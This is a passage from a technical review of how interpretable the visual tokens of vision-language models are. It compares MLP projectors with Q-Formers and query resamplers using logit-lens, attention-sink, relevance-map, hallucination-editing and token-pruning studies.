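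The high-norm tokens can also contain a summary without being necessary, since ordinary patch embeddings hold much of the same information. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a similar redundancy in versions of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the high-norm patches. A classifier given the class token and the average patch embedding did not consistently improve when it was also given the registers. This redundancy would explain why Neo and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both saw little difference when they removed the high-norm tokens.

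Luo and colleagues report that each high-norm token receives about seven times as much attention from the generated text as an ordinary token, but Fan and colleagues report that high-norm tokens receive little attention from the language model. The two groups may be describing partly different tokens. Fan and colleagues select tokens with a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, which LLaVA doesn't use, while Luo and colleagues use a threshold of 100.

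The role of these tokens also depends on the encoder. *Tango* (2026) reports that some of them appear in the same corner positions for every input in SigLIP and are mostly unrelated to the image as a whole. In PVT, an encoder that reduces its grid in stages, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that high-norm embeddings were worse than ordinary ones for classifying images (63.5% against 69.3%). For LLaVA-1.5, the evidence suggests that the tokens summarise the image, but that the model doesn't need this summary. Such a token could cause a heat map for "cat" to highlight a patch of empty wall.

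### Training the tokens to match their regions

In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) try to make heat maps more accurate through training. They argue that visual information spreads to the text tokens inside the language model, so visual tokens lose their connection to their own regions and the maps blur.

In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still wrote detailed descriptions when the generated words could get image information only through the question's tokens, which is evidence that this information spreads to the text. But copying information to the text doesn't remove it from the visual tokens, and when the image comes first, the attention mask prevents the later text from changing them. The blur in the visual tokens more likely comes from other visual tokens, or from their states moving towards a prediction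 of the next word.

Their remedy is an extra training loss based on the logit lens. For a word v, such as "cat", and a visual token s, let p(v | s) be the probability that the lens gives the word at the last layer. The loss is

L_lens = average over tokens inside the object's box of −log p(v | s) + average over tokens outside it of −log(1 − p(v | s))

The first term raises the word's probability inside the box, and the second lowers it elsewhere. The full training loss is the usual text loss plus 0.5 × L_lens.

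To test the maps, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki turned them into outlines of the objects described in RefCOCO. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage of the area covered by either:

| Model | Unmodified | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |

The extra loss clearly improves the maps, but it trains them directly on boxes from the same family of datasets. A box around a cat usually includes some carpet, so the loss also raises the probability of "cat" for those carpet patches. The training may also hide other content. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that it doesn't suppress related words such as "kitten", but the probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "cat" lowers the total for everything else.

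A test on new images and kinds of object gives better evidence that the model itself improved. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked for the coordinates of an object's centre, its median error was 13.6 pixels before fine-tuning, 13.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2 after fine-tuning with the extra loss. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a test of general visual questions, hardly changed, going from 78.8% to 79.0%.

### How far can a heat map be trusted?

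Attention heat maps can also highlight areas outside the relevant object. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten recent models on questions about small objects in large photographs. In seven of them, a few image tokens outside the relevant object received 24% to 81% of all attention to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both use patch mergers, the token with the most attention was almost never on the object.

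The researchers then edited the keys of these sink tokens so they no longer attracted attention. After the edit, the token with the most attention was on the object in 47% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 72% for InternVL3.5-8B, while accuracy changed by at most three points. The original maps had therefore highlighted places that contributed almost nothing to the answers. The exception was Gemma-4, whose sink tokens did contribute to the output.

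Maps made with a lens avoid this problem, but they miss a lot. With the embedding lens, Fan and colleagues found the correct label for only about 2% of the tokens inside objects' bounding boxes at the input, and about 10% after layer 7. A blank patch on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the object isn't there.

Even an accurate heat map of the visual tokens may not show what the model used to answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B one image but replaced the text tokens' states with those from a run on another image. When the question asked what an object was, 97% of answers on natural images matched the image behind the visual tokens. When it asked how two objects were arranged, 91% matched the image behind the text tokens, which had already taken in the spatial information. A heat map of late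 visual tokens is therefore more relevant to questions about what an object is than to questions about how objects are arranged.

For models with an MLP projector, a heat map is reasonable evidence of roughly where information about an object is stored. It is much less reliable for a single patch, an object's exact outline or a property such as colour or number. To test whether the answer depends on the highlighted area, researchers can replace the tokens there and their neighbours, then compare the effect with replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere. If the answer doesn't change, the area may still matter, because Salazar and colleagues found that models can switch to another route when an intervention blocks the usual one.

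## What do tokens from learned queries represent, and can they be read?

Researchers can't check a learned query's token against a fixed patch, but they can trace which patches the query drew on in a given image. If the token is in the language model's sequence, they can also apply the logit lens to it. Researchers have done both with Q-Formers.

### Tracing a caption back to the patches

In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5 that differed only in the connector. One kept the MLP projector, and another used a Q-Former with 64 learned queries to turn 576 patch embeddings into 64 tokens. They then made relevance maps, which estimate how much each word of a caption depends on each patch. For one word, the method works as follows:

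1. Run the model with the correct caption as the target and store the attention weights A of every layer.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇A, which measures how much the word's score would change with each attention weight.
3. In each layer, multiply the weights by their gradients, set negative products to zero and average over the attention heads. The result is a matrix Ā.
4. Start with an identity matrix R, in which each position is relevant only to itself, and update it layer by layer with R ← R + Ā R.

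Applied to the language model, this gives a text-to-query map with one number for each visual token. Applied to the connector, it gives a query-to-patch map with one row per query and one column per patch. The full map is their product:

text-to-patch = text-to-query × query-to-patch

Suppose there are two queries and three patches, and the word "dog" has a relevance of 0.9 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2. Query 1 has relevances of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to the three patches, and query 2 has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The relevance of "dog" to the first patch is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and its relevances to the second and third are 0.10 and 0.17. A patch scores highly only if the word depends on a query that used that patch.

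Yao and colleagues average the maps of a caption's words to get a map for the whole caption. With the MLP projector, the query-to-patch map is the identity matrix because each token comes from one patch.

These maps show where information may have come from, but not what it was. They also stop at the connector's input, so they leave out the mixing between patches inside the image encoder.

### What the 64 queries drew on

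In a photograph of zebras, different queries took information from whole zebras, parts of their bodies, their black-and-white texture and the distant background. In another photograph, some queries took information from a skateboard and others from the sea.

Some queries had near-duplicate attention maps. In a picture of several remote controls, two queries attended to the same panel of the same remote. This Q-Former has only one cross-attention layer, where a query affects the image content of its token only through its attention weights, so two queries with the same weights in every head would gather the same content. The maps average over heads, so similar maps make duplicate content likely but don't prove it. Yao and colleagues also describe patterns that repeat across images, but in their figure caption the repetition is between queries for the same image.

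Their main example of lost detail is a remote with purple and red buttons. With the MLP projector, the relevance map for the caption highlighted the correct remote among several similar ones. With the Q-Former, the maps of the individual queries missed the buttons. Its caption depended mainly on three of the 64 tokens, and the final map highlighted the wrong area.

The Q-Former version also missed a boy's red and white tennis shoes, but it found a small orange Nissan truck in traffic, mostly through one query. That query was also among the three most relevant in the picture of the remotes, so it doesn't seem to specialise in one kind of object.

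Yao and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former discarded the colour of the buttons and that the language model could not recover it. The maps alone can't establish this, because a softmax gives every patch some weight and the colour could also have reached a query through neighbouring patch embeddings. A better test would be to ask the model what colour the buttons are, or to train a probe to predict it from the 64 tokens.

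The maps are also just a few examples from one training setup. The Q-Former had one self-attention layer and one cross-attention layer and was trained on the 1.2 million examples of LLaVA-1.5. Its starting weights came from BLIP-2, whose Q-Former has 12 blocks.

### Double abstraction

Yao and colleagues distinguish compression, which reduces the number of tokens, from abstraction, which extracts concepts such as objects and their attributes. A Q-Former does both. The language model then extracts concepts again, with the user's question available. Yao and colleagues call this "double abstraction" and object to it because the language model can't use anything the connector left out, and because the connector has to learn a hard task that the language model can already do.

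One proposal is to have the connector only compress. It divides the patch grid into equal windows, averages the patch embeddings in each window and applies a two-layer MLP. With 2-by-2 windows, this turns 576 patches into 144 tokens, each from a known region of the image. The pooling step has no trainable parameters.

The benchmark tests used 144 tokens rather than the 64 in the maps. The C-Abstractor is the convolutional connector from *Honeybee*:

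| Connector | Tokens | VQAv2 | TextVQA | VizWiz | RefCOCO | Six spatial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | 576 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 50.2 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 40.9 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 70.9 | 55.9 | 47.8 | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 43.4 | 56.0 |

The abstract gives pooling's gains as 7.1% for locating objects, 2.9% for open-ended questions and 0.9% for general benchmarks. These figures match its average relative improvements over the C-Abstractor, so they understate its lead over the Q-Former. On the three tests of locating objects, pooling averaged 40.4 and the Q-Former averaged 12.4. The exception is VizWiz, where the Q-Former did best. A resampler also did best on VizWiz in *TokenPacker*.

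Pooling scored better in this setup, but double abstraction may not be the reason. As in Lin and colleagues' test, the Q-Former may have needed more data, since its training loss fell slowly. Abstracting twice also can't be harmful in itself, because a model with an MLP projector does it too. Its image encoder extracts concepts before the connector receives anything.

Yao and colleagues write that pooling may erase fine detail at high compression, and that the choice of connector tends to matter little when training resources are abundant. Double abstraction is therefore better understood as a disadvantage when training data is limited than as a permanent defect of learned queries.

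### The logit lens on InstructBLIP and LLaVA

*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to both kinds of visual token, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP, which has a Q-Former, and LLaVA-1.5, which has an MLP projector.

For an object o, they calculated the probability that the lens gives to its name at every visual token i and every layer l, and kept the highest value:

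c(o) = max over i and l of softmax(U hᵢₗ)ₒ

Here hᵢₗ is the token's state and U is the output matrix. They call c(o) the internal confidence.

Each model described 5,000 COCO photographs, and Jiang and colleagues checked which of the objects it mentioned were really there. They then measured how well the internal confidence separated real objects from invented ones. The baseline was the probability the model gave to the object's name when writing the caption. For the area under the ROC curve, 0.5 is chance:

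| Model | ROC area, visual tokens | ROC area, baseline | Average precision, visual tokens | Average precision, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Tokens from learned queries can resemble words. For one photograph, InstructBLIP's internal confidence was 99.8% for "cake" and 97.5% for "fork", but 0.4% for "bowl", which the caption also mentioned. It was 25.5% for "man", the caption's main subject, perhaps because other words for a person shared the probability.

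The test starts from a known word and keeps its best match, so it doesn't show how many of InstructBLIP's 32 visual tokens have a readable meaning.

Jiang and colleagues also used the lens to outline objects, but only in LLaVA. They arranged the confidence values in the 24 by 24 grid of patches, enlarged the grid to the size of the image and applied a threshold. The outlines had an average overlap of 54.3% with the true ones, compared with 39.3% for outlines from LLaVA's attention. They chose LLaVA because its image encoder preserves the link between patches and image features. InstructBLIP's encoder also produces a grid of patch embeddings, and the link is lost only later, in the Q-Former.

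### Are InstructBLIP's tokens easier to read?

The ROC areas of 0.83 and 0.68 suggest that the Q-Former's tokens are easier to read than LLaVA's, but the comparison has two problems.

Internal confidence is a maximum over far more values in LLaVA than in InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP has 32 visual tokens and 32 layers, which gives 1,024 values per word. LLaVA has 576 visual tokens and the same number of layers, which gives 18,432. If every value had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being misleadingly high, an absent object would have at least one such value about 10% of the time in InstructBLIP and 84% of the time in LLaVA. Real values aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller, but it still puts LLaVA at a disadvantage.

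Each model was also tested on its own captions, so the hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP's captions may have been easier to detect with any method.

Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, repeated the measurement with more models and a second dataset. The table gives the ROC areas for internal confidence as percentages:

| Test | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 7B models, Jiang and colleagues | 83 | 68 |
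| COCO, 7B models, Lai and colleagues | 81.6 | 73.5 |
| COCO, 13B models, Lai and colleagues | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Objects365, 7B models, Lai and colleagues | 71.5 | 70.5 |

InstructBLIP's lead is smaller in the repeated test and disappears with the larger models. On Objects365, which has 365 object categories, compared with COCO's 80, the one-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

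Lai and colleagues also tested the probability that the model gave to the object's name when writing the caption. On COCO, this alone reached 78.4% for InstructBLIP and 65.2% for LLaVA. Reading the visual tokens added only about 3 points for InstructBLIP and 8 for LLaVA, so most of InstructBLIP's lead came from the caption probability. These scores conflict with the weak baseline of 0.55 that Jiang and colleagues report. The two groups differ in how they handle names made of several word pieces, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

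Another method they tested, Contextual Lens, is closer to LatentLens. It takes the state of the object's name in the generated caption and finds the visual token with the most similar state. Its area under the ROC curve on COCO was 73.9% for InstructBLIP and 70.8% for LLaVA.

By these measures, the presence of a named object can be read from a Q-Former's tokens about as well as from an MLP projector's. None of the tests measures what an arbitrary token encodes.

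### Removing an object from the tokens

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the language model uses the content that the lens detects. They took a vector t for an object's name from one layer of the language model. At another layer, they changed every visual token k that had a positive dot product with t:

k′ = k − α ((k · t) / ‖t‖²) t

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of k that lies along t. In general, it multiplies that part by 1 − α, so a larger α reverses it. The best settings and results were:

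| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the edited visual tokens | 1 | 19 |
| Layer of the word vector | 2 | 21 |
| α | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Invented objects removed, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real objects removed, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Invented objects in all captions, before | 4,545 | 4,372 |
| Invented objects in all captions, after removing them together | 2,672 | 3,348 |

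In both models, the edit usually made an invented object disappear from the caption. This is good evidence that the language model uses this part of the tokens, although both edits reversed the part along t rather than just removing it. The total number of invented objects fell less, by 41% and 23%, presumably because the rewritten captions contained new ones. The number of correctly mentioned objects hardly changed.

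The model still recognised most real objects after the edit, so it must be able to recognise them from something other than the direction of their name. The word found by the logit lens is therefore only part of how the tokens encode a real object, in both InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

### Why does editing work at different layers?

Jiang and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and rejected any that lowered the number of correctly mentioned objects. In LLaVA, a wide range of combinations worked, and the middle layers were best. In InstructBLIP, most combinations damaged the captions, and only edits in the first few layers worked well.

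They say they don't fully understand this, but suggest that LLaVA's fine-tuning is responsible. Training LLaVA's language model on images could have brought the states of visual tokens closer to those of words. InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen during training.

The comparison can't test this suggestion, because the two models differ in both connector and training. The suggestion also fits poorly with two other results. If visual tokens aligned with words because of fine-tuning, the logit lens should have worked worse on InstructBLIP, but it worked at least as well with the 7-billion-parameter models. Krojer and colleagues also found that most MLP tokens were readable in frozen language models, and that also training the language model made only a small difference. Fine-tuning could still make tokens easier to edit without making them much easier to read.

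The connector could matter because a token from a learned query often combines several objects. Suppose the vectors for "chair" and "table" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. A token that contains only "table" has a dot product of 1 with the "table" vector, and removing "chair" with α = 1.5 lowers it to 0.625. For a token that is the sum of both vectors, the dot product falls from 1.5 to 0.375. Removing the chair does more damage to the table when both are in the same token. With α = 1, both tokens would end up at 0.75, so the difference comes from subtracting more than the token's full component along "chair".

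To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a Q-Former with a fine-tuned language model and an MLP projector with a frozen one. *DeCo* includes a Q-Former version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model was fine-tuned with LoRA, and Shukor and Cord (2024) trained a LLaVA-1.5 with an MLP projector and a frozen language model in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*. Repeating the edits on these two models would show which difference matters more.

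### Visual tokens compared with the instruction

The logit lens also works at the positions of the user's instruction, which come after the image and can contain information from it. In most of the models Lai and colleagues compared, it separated real from invented objects better at these positions than at the visual tokens, by at least 8 points of area under the ROC curve. In InstructBLIP, the visual tokens did better, at 80% compared with 72% for the instruction.

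Lai and colleagues attribute this to the Q-Former's long training on matching images with text, which they say taught it to filter out misleading visual features. The cause could also be where the model combines information from different patches. In LLaVA, a visual token mostly represents one region, and the instruction positions are among the first places where information from the whole image comes together. In InstructBLIP, the learned queries combine this information before the language model starts. InstructBLIP's frozen language model may also be worse at moving image information into the instruction. Testing a Q-Former trained without the matching stage would help separate these explanations.

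Words from the instruction can also enter InstructBLIP's visual tokens through the Q-Former. The caption experiments avoid this problem because "Please describe the image in detail" names no object. When a question does name an object, a lens is best tested first on images that don't contain that object. On POPE, which consists of questions such as "Is there a bag in this image?", internal confidence was close to chance for both InstructBLIP (52.0%) and LLaVA (54.4%). LLaVA's visual tokens can't depend on a question that comes after them, so leaked words can't be the only reason for these results.

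### Small transformers between frozen networks

Shukor and Cord studied frozen language models that received images, video or sound. Most of their connectors were small transformers, which mix information from the whole input before the language model receives it, so their results are relevant to query resamplers but don't isolate the effect of learned queries.

Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens and words remain in clearly different regions of the language model's vector space. In Vicuna, the average visual token and the average caption word had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The logit lens also gave different vocabulary distributions for visual tokens and text at every depth. They conclude that the connector doesn't fully translate images into words.

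The tokens may still be readable, because a large part common to all visual tokens can again hide differences between them that correspond to words. The similarity was much higher inside the layers, at about 0.45 just after the attention step.

The similarity to text also rose during connector training, and models with higher similarity performed better and hallucinated fewer objects. Some of this evidence compares successive stages of the same training run, where most measures improve together, so the correlation doesn't show that greater similarity causes better performance.

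*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) looks for concepts instead of single words. It studies DePALM, in which a transformer compresses each image to just 10 visual tokens for a frozen language model. The method takes states from layer 31 of 32 and approximates each state x as a sum of 20 concept vectors u₁ to u₂₀:

x ≈ Σₖ vₖ uₖ, with every weight vₖ ≥ 0

It learns a separate set of concepts for each of several common objects, such as dogs, buses and cakes. It illustrates each concept with the five images that have the highest weight for it and up to 15 matching vocabulary entries. The images can help identify a concept that has no good one-word name. By layer 31, however, attention has mixed information between positions, so a concept found there can't be assigned to one of the 10 visual tokens.

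The unreadable vectors in *ClipCap* also came from learned inputs, a set of trained constants fed to its small transformer. Many of those vectors may have mostly contained the constants themselves and so hardly changed from image to image.

### Using LatentLens on a query resampler

None of the 15 models that Krojer and colleagues tested uses learned queries that attend to the whole image, so their finding that most visual tokens are interpretable may not apply to query resamplers.

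The search would work without changes, and the collection of stored text states can be fairly small. With only 1% of the states, which take up about 250 megabytes, an average of 67.3% of tokens were still interpretable across three model pairs, compared with 71.6% with the full collection.

The results would be harder to evaluate because, with no patch to mark, the judge could only decide whether the words fit something in the whole picture. This test is easier to pass, especially for common words such as "man" or "wall". A fair baseline would be to judge the same words against a different photograph.

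This baseline would also help with a problem specific to learned queries. A Perceiver Resampler adds the result of each attention step to the query, so part of the query can remain in the final token. A lens might then return the same words for that query whatever the image. Subtracting the token's average over many images would remove the constant part and leave the part that depends on the image.

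### Flamingo has no visual tokens to read in its text sequence

Each image appears only as a marker in Flamingo's text sequence, so there are no image positions to apply the logit lens to. The marker itself is a text position, and its state combines information from the image with information from earlier text.

Applying the language model's output matrix directly to Flamingo's 64 visual tokens wouldn't help. The tokens have a width of 1,536, while the matrix needs vectors of the language model's width. Even if the widths matched, training never required the tokens to be in the same space as the language model's states.

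Each gated cross-attention layer does convert them into that space. For one attention head, the layer adds the following to the state at a text position:

tanh(α) Σⱼ aⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here α is the layer's gate, xⱼ is the j-th visual token, aⱼ is its attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The vector W_O W_V xⱼ has the same width as the language model's hidden states, so a researcher could multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix to see which words score highest. This would produce a separate reading of the same visual token for each head in each layer, and none of the readings would include what later layers do with the result.

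BLIP-2 has a milder version of this problem when its language model is FlanT5. The visual tokens enter FlanT5's encoder, but the output matrix belongs to the decoder, so applying the logit lens to the encoder's states would use a matrix that was never trained to decode them. The OPT version has a single stack of layers, so the lens can be applied in the usual way.

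## When does a finding about one connector mislead about the other?

Researchers who want to know whether a finding holds for both kinds of connector often test it on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. *Visual Funnel* (2025), for example, uses the 7-billion-parameter versions of both to show that its method works across designs. Both language models are versions of Vicuna, but the two systems differ in much more than the connector:

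| | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | two-layer MLP | Q-Former |
| Visual tokens | 576 | 32 |
| Image side (pixels) | 336 | 224 |
| Image encoder | CLIP ViT-L | EVA-CLIP ViT-G |
| Language model | trained further on images | frozen |
| Losses that train the connector | text prediction | contrastive, matching and captioning, then text prediction |
| Connector receives the question | no | yes |

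Any of these rows could explain a difference between the two models. Qwen-VL helps separate these explanations. It has learned queries, but its developers trained its language model on images, gave it 256 visual tokens and trained its resampler only on text prediction. If Qwen-VL behaves like LLaVA on a test, learned queries alone can't explain why InstructBLIP behaves differently. The pairs that Krojer and colleagues trained also help, because they have the opposite combination, an MLP projector with a frozen language model.

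### Does a token stand for a place?

In LLaVA, a visual token's index gives its place in the image. Some methods depend on this, so they have no equivalent for a query resampler. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each feature, they found the five images that activated it most and asked a larger model what the activated patches had in common.

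The descriptions were scored with CLIPScore and an overlap score, which compares the activated area with an automatically generated outline of the thing described. At layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, the features had a CLIPScore of 24.9 and an overlap of 0.31, compared with random baselines of 18.2 and 0.005.

InstructBLIP's features scored 28.0 on CLIPScore, compared with 17.7 for a random baseline, so they also had recognisable meanings. Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate the overlap because InstructBLIP has only 32 visual tokens, but the real obstacle is that those tokens don't form a grid over the image. Qwen-VL's 256 tokens couldn't produce a map either, whereas a projector with only 36 tokens in a 6 by 6 grid could produce a coarse one.

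### Deleting a dog

For a resampler, the closest equivalent to deleting an object's tokens in LLaVA is deleting the queries that attend to the object most, but the two deletions differ.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a ball in a garden, and the dog covers 40 of the 576 patches. In LLaVA, the 40 tokens for those patches might contain only 70% of the information about the dog, because the image encoder has spread the rest to other patches. They might also contain 5% of the information about the ball and 3% about the garden.

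In a resampler with 32 queries, suppose five queries each give 60% of their attention to the dog, 15% to the ball and 25% to the garden. The other 27 each give 5% to the dog, 1% to the ball and 94% to the garden. If attention measures information, the dog's total is 5 × 0.60 + 27 × 0.05 = 4.35. The five queries supply 3.00 of this, or 69%. The same calculation for the ball and the garden gives:

| Content | Lost with LLaVA's 40 dog tokens | Lost with the resampler's five dog queries |
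|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70% | 69% |
| Ball | 5% | 74% |
| Garden | 3% | 5% |

Both models might stop mentioning the dog, so a researcher who checked only for the dog would get the same result for both. But the resampler would also lose information about the ball, because the same five queries attended to the ball's patches.

The remainder is also distributed differently in the two connectors. Part of LLaVA's remaining 30% is probably in the tokens around the dog, which is why deleting a ring of neighbours did so much extra damage in the experiments by Neo and colleagues. The resampler's remaining 31% is spread thinly over 27 queries. Consecutive queries are not neighbours in the image, so there is no ring to delete. The five queries that attend most to a dog may also change from one photograph to another.

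In real models, attention weights are a poorer measure of information than in this example. A query that places only 5% of its attention weight on the dog might still encode the word "dog" well, and in a Q-Former, self-attention can copy information about the dog from one query to another.

Another option is to block the 40 dog patches at the resampler's input, so that none of the 32 queries can attend to them. Unlike deletion in LLaVA, this also increases the queries' attention to the remaining patches, because the softmax makes their weights add up to one again. A query that gave 60% of its attention to the dog and 15% to the ball now gives the ball 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%.

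### How many tokens can a model do without?

Sink and dead tokens make up about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, and Fan and colleagues could remove either group without harm. A resampler won't necessarily have the same share, but the evidence doesn't show a simple contrast between the two connector types.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, removed the visual tokens that received the least attention after the language model's second layer. These are the average scores on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks:

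| Model | Visual tokens | None removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 576 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 256 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 61.7 |

Qwen-VL-Chat has a resampler, but its score fell barely more than LLaVA's when half the visual tokens were removed. With 90% removed, it had only about 26 tokens left and still did better than the smaller LLaVA with 58. The larger LLaVA lost about the same proportion of its score as Qwen-VL-Chat, so the size of the language model seems to matter at least as much as the connector.

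InstructBLIP was more sensitive to early token removal. On four other benchmarks, removing half its tokens after layer 2 lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's average from 45.7 to 44.2, while LLaVA-1.5-13B stayed at about 57.8. Removing them after layer 5 instead left InstructBLIP at 45.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former has already lost information by reducing the number of tokens, so the model tolerates less further loss.

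The Qwen-VL-Chat result suggests that the token budget matters more here than learned queries do. Half of InstructBLIP's budget is only 16 tokens. The recovery at layer 5 also fits this explanation, since information can pass to the text tokens for three more layers before the visual tokens are removed. A visual token removed after layer 2 or 5 therefore wasn't necessarily empty. Fan and colleagues removed tokens before the first layer, which is a stricter test.

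### Does the best layer carry over?

Jiang and colleagues found that removing an object from the visual tokens worked best at layer 1 in InstructBLIP and layer 19 in LLaVA-1.5. Anyone who used LLaVA's setting on InstructBLIP would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the method doesn't work there.

It is tempting to explain this by the connector, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, do so for a similar result. They looked for the neurons in the language model that contribute most to the answer to a factual question. If a is a neuron's activation at the last position, w is the vector it adds to the residual stream and u is the answer's vector in the output matrix, the neuron's score is

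s = a (u · w)

When a question named its subject in text alone, InstructBLIP's highest-scoring neurons were in the deep layers. When the question included an image, they were in shallower layers. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, they were mostly deep in both cases. Fu and colleagues attribute the shallow neurons to the Q-Former and LLaVA's deep ones to its projector, but Qwen-VL has a resampler and shows the same pattern as LLaVA. The cause could be InstructBLIP's frozen language model, its small number of tokens or its early access to the question.

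The shift may not be consistent even within InstructBLIP. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023), whose contribution scores Fu and colleagues build on, examined 1,000 captioned images and found the relevant neurons mainly in the higher layers of both LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Captions and factual questions may depend on different neurons.

The best layer also varies among models with projectors. For LLaVA-NeXT, Jiang and colleagues edited the visual tokens at layer 24 instead of 19, although they chose it from examples, not by a full search. *Towards Lossless Ultimate Vision Token Compression for VLMs* (2025) discards all visual tokens from a chosen layer on. That layer was 8 for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, 12 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 14 and 20 for two sizes of InternVL2.5. With another pruning method, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision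 model's performance collapsed under the settings used for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Differences in the norms of visual tokens may be part of the reason a finding about one connector misleads about the other. Fan and colleagues multiplied LLaVA's projected tokens by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The early layers normally leave these tokens almost unchanged, but after the scaling they changed them about as much as they change text tokens. The model's understanding of images also got worse. If two connectors produce tokens with different norms, a visual token at layer 5 may have barely changed in one model and been heavily processed in the other.

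### From resamplers to projectors

Findings about resamplers mislead about MLP projectors mostly when the Q-Former is treated as representative of all connectors. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover little information about where objects are from frozen Q-Formers. This doesn't show that connectors in general discard spatial detail. LLaVA's tokens also do badly on position probes, but their order provides the position information missing from the individual vectors.

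The finding doesn't hold equally even for the two Q-Formers that Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested. InstructBLIP's was clearly worse at locating a described object, although it was initialized from BLIP-2's. The early layers of the two performed similarly on a test of spatial relations. The researchers suspect that InstructBLIP's Q-Former lost some detail during instruction tuning because its language model is good enough to keep the text loss low without it. They didn't test this, but the two Q-Formers have the same basic design, so the difference most likely comes from their training.

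Saying that the language model receives ready-made concepts is a reasonable description of what the Q-Former's losses encourage, and the LatentLens readings suggest that it is partly true of projectors too. However, a projector never combines the evidence from 40 dog patches into one token, so any combining has to happen in the encoder or the language model. In LLaVA, locating objects also depends on further processing inside the language model. The description is therefore fair for the kind of thing a projected token shows, but misleading about where it is or how many there are.

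Visual tokens depend on the question in InstructBLIP, but not in LLaVA or in most models with resamplers. Descriptions of "the Q-Former" can obscure this difference. For instance, Pantazopoulos and colleagues write that its queries are informed by the input text and cite both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, although BLIP-2's basic form doesn't give the Q-Former the question.

### Synthetic images and the missing Q-Former

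Some studies compare a model with a Q-Former to one without. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, tested whether vision-language models hallucinate more on synthetic pictures. They had GPT-4V describe a photograph, corrected the description with GPT-3.5 and human annotations, then generated new pictures from it with Stable Diffusion and kept those whose content best matched the photograph. Most models did worse on the synthetic versions. For example, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell from 90.0% to 84.4%.

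Gao and colleagues report that "turning off" the Q-Former narrows this gap and brings the tokens of synthetic and natural pictures closer together. They compared two versions of MiniGPT-4, one with a Q-Former and the language model Vicuna, and one with LLaMA-2-Chat and no Q-Former. The language model therefore changed along with the connector, and so did the number of visual tokens, unless the replacement connector also produced 32.

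Their comparison of projectors has the same problem, because the language model changes along with the projector. The gap was 4.35 points for a LLaVA with an MLP and Vicuna, and 6.41 for one with a single linear layer and LLaMA-2-Chat. The gap was smaller with LLaMA-2-Chat in MiniGPT-4 but larger with it in LLaVA, so a language model that always narrows the gap can't explain both comparisons. The language model could still have different effects in the two families, which also differ in their training.

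The study's main results give little reason to blame the Q-Former or resamplers in general. The table shows how many points three models lost on synthetic pictures in two benchmarks. The POPE figures are for accuracy on its randomly chosen objects, and the AMBER figures are for the overall score:

| Model | Connector | Loss on POPE | Loss on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | linear projector | 2.4 | 6.6 |
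| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP projector | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen-VL | query resampler | 7.7 | 3.8 |

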